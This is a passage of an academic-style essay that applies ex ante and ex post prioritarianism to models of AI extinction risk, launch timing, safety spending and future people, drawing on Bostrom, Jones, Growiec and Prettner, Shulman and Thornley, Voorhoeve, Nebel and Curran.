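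The curve describes what is good for each person, and Bostrom keeps it separate from priority for the worse off. An extra year may benefit a short-lived person more than a long-lived one, and a prioritarian would also give that benefit more weight.

In the launch-or-never example, people's own caution lowers the acceptable risk slightly, and moral priority for the worse off lowers it further. If the value of a whole life to the person who lives it is its length to the power 0.74, each 33-year-old would rationally accept a risk of up to 95%, down from 97% without this caution. A utilitarian and an ex ante prioritarian would accept the same risk on everyone's behalf. An ex post prioritarian who gives priority to the worse off by taking the square root of each life's value would accept only 89%.

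Using both curves is the double counting that Otsuka warns against if they rest on the same evidence. Suppose surveys show that people value their lives in proportion to the square root of years lived, which makes the highest acceptable risk 91%. If an analyst then cites people's reluctance to gamble as a reason to take the square root again, the limit falls to 86%, although nobody has given a moral reason for the second step. An ex ante prioritarian who averaged years would err in the other direction, accepting a risk of 97% for people who would accept only 91% for themselves.

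### Whether priority favours an earlier launch

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the interests of the worse off makes the best launch date earlier, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. The old and the sick are also less able to wait for a safer system.

Bostrom argues that the higher life expectancy in rich countries more than offsets the younger populations of poor countries, which could otherwise weaken the argument because young people can wait longer. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can be more than 25 years. The gap in average remaining years of life is much smaller, but people in rich countries still have more years left.

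The argument also depends on how lifespan affects who counts as worse off. Bostrom considers four possibilities:

| What makes someone better off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years left to live | The old | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Later |
| A longer life in total | Those whose lives would be short, who in rich countries tend to be older | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
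| Reaching about 70, with little to gain afterwards | The young | Later |

Bostrom rejects the second option with an example. Two people aged 10 and 20 have a disease that will kill both of them at 30, and there is one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim because they have lived less so far. Both versions of prioritarianism agree, because they consider whole lives and the drug would raise either person's total from 30 years to 50.

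Bostrom objects to the fourth option. He argues that later years seem less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, many old people value staying alive highly. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

The third option fits the whole-life measure of well-being best. In it, Bostrom gives more weight to people whose lives would be short without superintelligence. This resembles ex ante prioritarianism, because the weight depends on people's prospects and not on how their lives turn out. The resemblance is only rough, because Bostrom never specifies how the weight changes once a launch has altered those prospects. The paper's seven appendices give the mathematics of the other models but contain no prioritarian formula.

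The version matters here, because ex post prioritarianism can reverse Bostrom's conclusion. Suppose a company could launch a system now with a 20% risk of killing everyone, or in ten years with a 5% risk. A 20-year-old would survive the wait, but a 75-year-old would die at 80 before the launch. Anyone alive after a successful launch would live another 1,400 years. Whether waiting is better depends on how many 20-year-olds there are for each 75-year-old. The minimum number that justifies waiting is:

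| Degree of priority | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| None (utilitarian) | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| γ = 1/2 (square root) | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| γ = 1 (logarithm) | 15.3 | 3.5 |
| γ = 2 | 82 | 1.1 |

If the company waits, the 75-year-old can expect a total of 80 years of life and the 20-year-old 1,360. An ex ante prioritarian therefore gives the older person much more weight and is more willing than a utilitarian to launch now, as Bostrom suggests. But the worst outcome for anyone is to be killed at 20 by an early launch. An ex post prioritarian gives the most weight to avoiding this, and so is more willing than a utilitarian to wait.

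Illness in young people gives an ex post prioritarian a stronger reason to hurry. If the person who can't wait is a 20-year-old who will die of an illness at 25, the ex post figure with the logarithm rises from 3.5 to 4.8. This is still slightly below the utilitarian figure of 5.1, because an early launch might also kill healthy 20-year-olds, who would die even younger. Bostrom's argument about the sick therefore has some force under both versions, but his argument about the old depends on the ex ante version.

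### Objections to Bostrom's approach

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for considering only people alive today and for focusing on their well-being instead of their preferences. Many people care about what happens after their own lifetimes, and most would probably not accept a substantial risk of everyone dying for the chance to live to 1,000. Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and argues that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence.

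Bostrom discusses concern for other people, but only for those who already exist. Old people may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, and young people an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents, so these wishes might roughly cancel out. The paper also warns that its models don't support any particular policy by themselves, since a badly designed pause, for instance, could push AI development into secret or military programmes.

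Haggstrom finds such disclaimers inadequate because policy makers may take the calculations literally. In online replies to similar objections, Bostrom said a view limited to existing people could be part of a more complex view and was worth working out separately, though he would not endorse it as the whole truth. He also argued that governments usually take an even narrower view and care relatively little about people in other countries.

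This is a reasonable defence of studying the model, but not of acting on it alone. The objection about consent applies equally to both versions of prioritarianism, since neither formula depends on who chose the risk.

### Trading survival for economic growth

Bostrom considers a launch that offers people more years of life, while other models consider one that mainly makes them richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In the simple version, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year. According to Stanford GSB, where Jones works, the model combines this growth with a 1% chance each year that AI ends the world.

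How long people would run the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines as they consume more. If the benefit follows the logarithm of consumption, they would run it for about 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a roughly 50-fold rise in consumption. If the yearly risk doubled, it would be best never to run the AI, according to *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute.

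Jones (2025) reports in later slides that the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less if the benefit of extra consumption declines faster as people get richer, with a risk-aversion parameter of 2 or 3. People who are already rich gain little from a fourth television and would rather have more years to enjoy what they have.

Jones does not apply a priority function but assumes that everyone is alike, so an ex ante prioritarian would accept the same risks as a utilitarian. To estimate the ex post limits, we can treat the one-in-three risk as a single gamble, which is only just worthwhile if success makes the rest of a person's life 50% better. For a 33-year-old with 40 units of well-being still to come, success would raise that to 60. These are the same numbers as in the case of 60 more years, so the ex post limit falls from 33% to 28% with the square root and 23% with the logarithm. The 2% limit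 falls to 1.7% and 1.4%, respectively.

The results change if AI also saves lives. Jones finds that even very risk-averse people would accept about a 25% risk of AI catastrophe if AI halved their risk of dying from other causes. Extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption, and to the person who dies, it makes little difference whether the cause is cancer or AI.

If both causes kill people at the same ages, both kinds of prioritarian can accept this reasoning and would want to minimise the total risk, as a utilitarian would. But disease mostly kills the old, while an AI catastrophe would kill people of all ages. Suppose AI would prevent 100 deaths from disease at 64 but might kill some people at 25, and that everyone would otherwise live to 81. A utilitarian would accept up to 30 expected deaths at 25. An ex post prioritarian would accept up to 25 with the square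 root, 20 with the logarithm and 12 with γ = 2. When both risks are low, an ex ante prioritarian would accept about 30.

### A much lower limit on acceptable risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare two futures. In one, humans stay in control and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over economic decisions. If its goals match human interests, growth rises to as much as 30% a year, but otherwise the AI kills everyone immediately. They then calculate the highest risk of extinction that an impartial planner would accept to get the faster growth. In their main case, they discount the future at 3% a year.

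With a risk-aversion parameter of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%. With a parameter of 1, which gives logarithmic utility, it is 45%. The limits differ because logarithmic utility can grow indefinitely, whereas with a parameter of 1.5 utility approaches a ceiling. If people are already close to it, even enormous wealth adds almost no utility.

How close people today are to the ceiling on utility depends on where the model sets the minimum level of consumption, at which utility is zero. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which puts their utility within 0.5% of the ceiling. If they consumed 100 times the minimum instead, the same equations would put the highest acceptable risk at about 6% rather than 0.28%. The 0.28% figure is therefore weak evidence about how much risk is acceptable, even for someone who accepts the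 rest of the model.

Growiec and Prettner's model includes a formula with a parameter for inequality aversion, but they set it aside in their calculations. An ex ante prioritarian would keep the 0.28% limit if everyone were alike. The ex post limit is harder to calculate because the planner adds up humanity's utility over an unlimited future and does not track individual lives. If the gains and losses had the same proportions as those of a 33-year-old who would otherwise live to 73, the limit would be 0.23% with the square root and 0.19% with the logarithm. These changes are much smaller than the increase from 0.28% to 45% when the risk-aversion parameter changes.

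Raising that parameter to give priority to the worse off would be another form of double counting, because the parameter describes how much a person gains from extra consumption in a given year.

Growiec and Prettner also estimate how much the planner would pay to make AI safe if society is going to build it anyway. Even with logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The share is so large partly because growth in the safe future continues at 30% a year indefinitely, so someone who gives up 87.5% of consumption there will soon be richer than people are today.

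### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will develop AI and asks how much it should invest in making AI safer. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so a similar effort might be justified.

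American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. This is more than a year's GDP per person. But the right amount to spend also depends on how much safety the money can buy. In the main case, Jones assumes that:

- AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in about ten years
- spending could remove at most half of this risk
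- spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part
- only people alive today count.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best amount is 8.3% of GDP. It rises to 29.5% if the planner also counts one future generation as large as the present one.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In a third, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or the money would have done little to reduce it.

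An ex ante prioritarian would agree with the 15.8% figure, since everyone in the model is alike. An ex post prioritarian would spend more, for the same reason as in Adler's calculation of what people could pay for a safety policy. Jones's representative person is 40 and has 40 years left. If well-being is proportional to years lived and a catastrophe would come at age 50, the best amount to spend rises to about 17% of GDP with the square root, 18% with the logarithm and 21% with γ = 2. The change is modest because each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before.

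In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply standard cost-benefit analysis to a set of policies. They consider catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war), they conclude that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade.

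They estimate that the policies would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. At least five-ninths of the world's population would die, so each American's risk falls by 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At a low value of $7 million per statistical life, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
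4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even with these cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a higher value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest part of the argument is the link between the money spent and the reduction in risk. The estimate of 0.1 points is based on judgement, not data, and covers all the policies together, most of which concern pandemics. Work on AI safety and governance is expected to cost only up to $10 billion, and its separate effect is not estimated.

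If the cost falls equally on similar Americans, an ex ante prioritarian would value the policies at the same $646 billion. For people aged 40 who would otherwise live to 80, the ex post value would be about $760 billion with the square root and $900 billion with the logarithm. Both versions support the policies if Americans would otherwise spend the money on themselves.

### When the money could help the global poor

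Shulman and Thornley's calculation shows whether Americans would get good value for their money, but not whether the money would do more good elsewhere. They note a case for counting benefits to people in other countries, which would make the policies look much better. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of an event that kills five billion people saves five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. But money spent on health or income in poor countries can also do a great deal of good.

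Suppose a typical victim of the catastrophe would have a lifetime well-being of 33 instead of 73. A health programme could save a young child in a poor country, raising the child's lifetime well-being from 2 to 40. Another programme could give small, certain gains to poor adults whose well-being is fixed at 25. If the catastrophe and the childhood disease each have a baseline risk of 1%, the comparisons are:

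| Degree of priority | Catastrophe deaths averted that equal one child saved, ex ante | Catastrophe deaths averted that equal one child saved, ex post | Gains to poor adults that equal one catastrophe death averted, ex ante | Gains to poor adults that equal one catastrophe death averted, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (utilitarian) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 40 | 40 |
| γ = 1/2 (square root) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 23 | 28 |
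| γ = 1 (logarithm) | 1.7 | 3.8 | 14 | 20 |
| γ = 2 | 3.2 | 29 | 5 | 10 |

Both kinds of prioritarian favour aid to the poor more strongly than a utilitarian does, but they disagree about which kind of aid matters most. An ex post prioritarian gives safety more weight than an ex ante one does when the alternative is a certain gain for poor adults, as in the earlier comparison with a person fixed at 25. The ex post prioritarian gives it less weight when the alternative is saving children, because a child who dies at two is much worse off than an adult who dies at 33. The figure of 29 depends heavily on the zero point of the scale, as do all ex post values for very short lives.

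To see what this means for a budget, suppose the health programme can save a child for $5,000. Spending $10 billion on it would save two million children. For AI safety to be a better use of the same money, it would have to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by at least this much:

| Degree of priority | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| None (utilitarian) | 0.04 percentage points | 0.04 percentage points |
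| γ = 1/2 (square root) | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| γ = 1 (logarithm) | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Nobody knows whether $10 billion of AI safety work would achieve any of these reductions. Their range is narrow compared with the disagreement over how effective such work is, so someone very confident in it could support the spending under either version, and a sceptic could reject it under both.

The catastrophe would also kill poor children, and saving them from it is as valuable as saving them from disease. If they made up a tenth of the victims, the required reduction with the logarithm would fall from 0.15 to 0.12 points for an ex post prioritarian and from 0.070 to 0.065 points for an ex ante one.

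## People not yet born: whether they have prospects to protect

Bostrom and Jones mostly count only people alive today. But if economic growth continues, most of the people who would be best off without a catastrophe have not been born. An ex post prioritarian can include them by applying *g* to the well-being of everyone who exists in each outcome. An ex ante prioritarian has to start from each person's expected well-being, which is unclear for someone who may never exist.

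### Why uncertain existence troubles the ex ante version

A person's expected well-being is an average over all possible outcomes, so the person needs a level of well-being in each of them. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, doubts that people have any level of well-being in outcomes where they never live. Gustafsson raises this doubt when discussing the idea of judging every plan from the beginning of history, when it was still possible that none of us would ever exist. Gustafsson suspects that ex ante approaches generally have this problem whenever it is uncertain who will exist.

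Someone who will be born in 2060 whatever we do has a level of well-being in every outcome, just as a living person does, so being born in the future does not itself prevent someone from having prospects. The difficulty arises only for people who might not exist, whether through chance or our choices.

Policies often affect who exists. A couple who conceive a month later will have a different child, so a policy that changes where people live and work soon changes who is born. Policies can also change how many people there are. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) gives the examples of climate policy, which affects death rates, and public education, which affects birth rates. Few of the people alive a century from now under one AI policy would ever exist under a very different one. It is hard to see how a policy could have wronged people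 who would not have lived without it, a puzzle philosophers call the non-identity problem.

### A richer person who is certain to exist

The simplest case is a future person whose existence doesn't depend on the policy. Suppose someone will certainly be born in 2060 and will have a lifetime well-being of 144, unless a later catastrophe kills them and leaves them at 25. The risk is 5%. The person in the standard example faces the same risk of ending up at 25 instead of 81. The table shows the value of a small cut in the future person's risk, as a multiple of the value of the same cut for the present person:

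| Degree of priority | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| None (utilitarian) | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| γ = 1/2 (square root) | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| γ = 1 (logarithm) | 1.20 | 1.49 |
| γ = 2 | 0.68 | 1.20 |

As before, an ex post prioritarian values protecting the richer person more when both people would fall to the same level. An ex ante prioritarian with γ = 2 values protecting the richer person less, because a 95% chance of a life at 144 is an excellent prospect. The gap widens as the future gets richer. If the future person's life would be at 900, the multiples with γ = 2 are 0.13 ex ante and 1.41 ex post.

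These figures don't depend on the date of birth, since a living person with the same possible lives would get the same values. But the catastrophe has to come after 2060, because if it killed everyone in 2050, this person would never exist.

### Counting non-existence as zero

One way to give possible people prospects is to assign zero to every outcome in which they never live. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016), in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, argue that this approach is coherent if zero marks a life that the person living it would rationally consider no better or worse than never existing, but they reject the approach because it leads to bad choices.

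In one of the paper's cases, either Jane or Kathy will exist, and we choose the probability of each. If both would have lives at wellbeing level 70, it shouldn't matter which probability we pick. If Jane's life would be better, we should make sure that she exists. But an ex ante prioritarian who counts non-existence as zero would want to give Kathy a chance too, because her prospects would otherwise be terrible. If Jane's life would be at 77 and Kathy's at 70, an ex ante prioritarian who took the square root of each person's expected wellbeing would give Jane only a 52% chance of existing.

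The same reasoning favours spreading the chance of existing over as many possible people as possible. Suppose a couple will have one child, with a well-being of 81. If it is certain which child they will have, the ex ante value, taken as the square root of expected well-being, is 9. If a hundred possible children each have a 1% chance of being born, each has an expected well-being of 0.81, and the total value is 90, even though the result is still one child with a well-being of 81.

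Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey explain the mistake in terms of complaints. If Kathy existed alongside Jane with a life at zero, she could object that nobody had given her a fair chance of a good life, but if she never exists, there is nobody to object.

### Prospects conditional on existence

An alternative proposal is to average a person's well-being over only those outcomes in which the person exists, which gives the person's conditional expected well-being. Life expectancy at birth is similar, since it measures how long a baby can expect to live if it is born, regardless of how likely its birth was. *Equality for Prospective People* (Voorhoeve 2021) mentions a British forecast of life expectancy for babies born in 2019, which fell from 91.6 years to 89.1.

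In Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's main case, a couple will have one child, who is equally likely to be a girl, Ann, or a boy, Bob. We can help the couple move to one of two places:

| Option | Ann's well-being, if she is born | Bob's well-being, if he is born |
|---|---|---|
| First place | 60 | 60 |
| Second place | 40 | 80 |

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think the first place is clearly better. A utilitarian is indifferent, and an egalitarian who cares only about inequality between people who exist can't easily explain the choice, because only one child will exist. A prioritarian can say that raising Ann from 40 to 60 matters more than raising Bob from 60 to 80. The two children could also stand for two possible generations, one born if the Earth warms by three degrees and the other if it warms by two.

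An ex ante prioritarian can reach this answer with a revised formula, which counts each person in proportion to their chance of existing:

**Ex ante value, conditional on existence** = Σᵢ (probability that *i* exists) × *g*(conditional expected well-being of *i*)

With the square root, the first place scores 7.75 and the second 7.63. Each place has the same score ex ante and ex post, because each child has only one possible level of well-being there. The two versions disagree only if the same child could have either level of well-being. If Ann were certain to be born and the second place gave her an equal chance of 40 or 80, an ex ante prioritarian would be indifferent between the places, but an ex post prioritarian would still prefer the first.

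Although prioritarianism succeeds in this case, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey are egalitarians. They assign each person a value that combines final well-being with conditional expected well-being. Each further increase in conditional expected well-being adds less to this value. They then compare outcomes by the equally distributed equivalent (EDE) of these values.

One of Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's reasons, familiar from Cathy's case, is that a prioritarian who gives weight to final well-being can choose against the interests of the only person affected. Another concerns how much total well-being we should give up to help the worse off. Leo and Maria will both exist, and we can either leave them at 40 and 80 or bring them both to the same level, slightly below 60. In a parallel case, only one of Nona and Oliver will exist, with equal chances and the same possible levels. A prioritarian who values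 well-being by its square root would accept a level as low as 58.3 in both cases. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think we should accept a larger loss of total well-being in Leo and Maria's case, since Leo would otherwise be worse off than someone who actually exists. As with Helen and Isaac, a prioritarian who accepts Separability will deny that this matters.

### Nebel's reply

Nebel (2017), in *Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People*, objects that valuing conditional prospects in this way can make every possible outcome worse. A doctor's patient will have a child and may have a rare medical condition. If she has it, the child will be Cat, whose life will be barely worth living. If she doesn't, the child will be Dan, whose life will be excellent. The doctor can't treat the condition but can ensure that Cat is born in either case, at the cost of making the child's life slightly worse:

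| Option | If the patient has the condition (55%) | If she does not (45%) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Cat, at 1 | Dan, at 81 |
| Ensure that Cat is born | Cat, at 0 | Cat, at 80 |

Doing nothing leads to a better life whether or not the patient has the condition. But intervening raises Cat's conditional expected well-being from 1 to 36. Nebel calculates that Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's theory assigns a value of 42 to intervening and 41.6 to doing nothing, if the expected part counts by its square root.

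The revised ex ante formula gives an even worse result. With the square root, intervention scores 6 and doing nothing scores 4.6. An ex post prioritarian would choose to do nothing, since the ex post scores are 4.0 for intervention and 4.6 for doing nothing. Conditional expected well-being gives possible people prospects, but an ex ante prioritarian who uses it still violates dominance.

In another version, the patient will have twins, and the second twin, Eve, will have a life at 1 or 81 whatever the doctor does. Doing nothing guarantees that the twins are equally well off. Nebel shows that Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey's theory can still favour intervening, because the twins' conditional prospects are unequal. If the chance of the condition is 20%, Eve's conditional expected well-being is 65, while Cat's would be 1 and Dan's 81. It is hard to see why these unequal prospects are unfair when the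 twins are certain to be equally well off.

Nebel proposes "person-affecting prioritarianism", which gives priority to people's complaints. Someone has a complaint about a choice if they would have been better off under an alternative and the choice did not maximise their conditional expected well-being. The complaint is stronger the more they lost and the worse off they are. On this view, we should choose the option with the weakest complaints, discounted by their probability, and use overall goodness to decide when there are no complaints. Ann would have a stronger complaint about the second place than Bob would have about the first, so we should choose the first. Neither Cat nor Dan would have a complaint if the doctor did nothing.

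This keeps the attractive judgement about Ann without the strange one about Cat. But people who never exist have no complaints, so they provide no complaint-based reason to prevent extinction. Living people would provide such reasons, while future people would affect the decision only through overall goodness. For simplicity, Nebel measures overall goodness without giving priority to the worse off.

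Voorhoeve has since revised the earlier theory. The newer version treats unequal prospects as unfair even between two possible people who will never both exist, though less so if one of them is very unlikely to exist. Voorhoeve rejects the charge that this version can recommend an option certain to turn out worse.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* points out that a person's prospects can depend on how the person is described. An ex ante prioritarian could instead consider the prospects of "the patient's child", whoever that turns out to be. This gives the right answer about Cat and Dan, because the child's expected well-being is 37 if the doctor does nothing and 36 otherwise. But it no longer favours the first place for Ann and Bob, because "the couple's child" has an expected well-being of 60 in both.

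### When the number of people can change

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey consider only choices that leave the number of people the same. Extinction would change that number, so a prioritarian also needs a way to compare populations of different sizes. Adler favours adding up *g*(*w*) − *g*(*c*) for everyone who exists in an outcome, where *c* is a fixed level of well-being. On the "total" view, *c* is the level at which a life is as good for a person as never existing. On the "critical-level" view, it is the level at which adding a person makes the outcome neither better nor worse.

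Adler defends these rules by extending Separability to choices that affect who exists. It would be odd if we needed to know how well past generations lived only when a policy might change the number of births. Averaging well-being has this flaw. Adding a person with well-being of 30 to a population of two people at 40 and 10 raises the average from 25 to 26.7, but adding the same person to a population of two people at 100 and 60 lowers it from 80 to 63.3.

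When outcomes are uncertain, Adler takes each life a person might have and multiplies its *g*(*w*) − *g*(*c*) by its probability. Outcomes in which the person never exists add nothing, so the ex post prioritarian doesn't have to say how well off a non-existent person would be.

Suppose a 5% risk of extinction in 2050 could prevent the birth of the person who would have a wellbeing level of 144. With the square root as the weighting function, each unit of risk removed is worth 12 − √*c*. This is 12 if *c* is zero and 7 if *c* is 25. The second value equals the ex post value of preventing that person's death at a wellbeing level of 25.

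The revised ex ante formula gives the same answers if we also subtract *g*(*c*) in that formula, because the person's conditional expected well-being is 144 however likely extinction is. The two versions therefore agree about people whom a catastrophe would prevent from being born, provided we know how well off each would be if born. They still disagree about people whom it would kill or leave badly off after birth.

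Adler doesn't choose between the total and critical-level views, and both have problems. If *c* is zero, *g* must be finite at zero, which rules out the logarithm. If *g* is instead the square root, 13 lives at wellbeing level 1 would be better than one life at level 144, while a utilitarian would need 145 lives at level 1. Nebel considers this kind of implication a particularly implausible version of Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that enough lives barely worth living are better than fewer excellent ones.

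### Whether many small claims add up

Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* that future people's claims to protection from catastrophe are very weak, even if we set the non-identity problem aside. Curran is arguing against longtermism, the view that we have compelling moral reasons to focus on improving the far future.

The argument uses an example with living people. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or he can fund AI security research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe killing all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation.

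Ex ante, each patient can claim rescue from almost certain death, while each member of the public can claim only a five-in-ten-million reduction in risk. Ex post, we consider the claims of whoever would die. If the risks were independent, Arthur could expect the research to prevent about 50 deaths. But since everyone shares the same risk, the research will almost certainly save nobody and has a tiny chance of saving 100 million people. Curran therefore discounts each of their claims by 99.99995%.

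Whether these weak claims can outweigh the patients' claims depends on whether we may add them up. Curran finds limits on aggregation plausible because of cases such as that of a man lying unconscious on a railway track. We should stop the train to save him, however many passengers will be late. Some theories with such limits never add up claims, and others do so only when the smaller claims are strong enough to be relevant to the larger ones.

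Curran tests relevance by asking whether someone may refuse to bear the smaller harm when bearing it would save another person from the larger one. It would be wrong to let a child choke because crossing the road to help carries a tiny risk of being run over. Tiny risks of death are therefore irrelevant when weighed against near-certain deaths, and Arthur should treat the patients.

This conclusion doesn't follow for prioritarians, who add up everyone's claims, however small. Suppose each patient would have a wellbeing of 25 without treatment and 81 with it, and everyone else would have 25 after a catastrophe and 81 otherwise. For an ex post prioritarian, the research is five times as valuable as the treatment, whatever the degree of priority. For an ex ante prioritarian, it is 3.9 times as valuable with the square root, 2.9 times with the logarithm and 1.5 times with γ = 2.

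Curran acknowledges that the argument may instead count against limits on aggregation, because such limits could also rule out ordinary protection against natural disasters. This conclusion seems more reasonable, since a society that ignored every small risk shared by millions of people would eventually suffer many preventable deaths.

An ex ante prioritarian would also choose the patients if γ were above about 2.6, because their prospects without treatment are so poor. A large enough increase in the number of people at risk would reverse that choice unless, as Curran argues, tiny risks are irrelevant to near-certain deaths.
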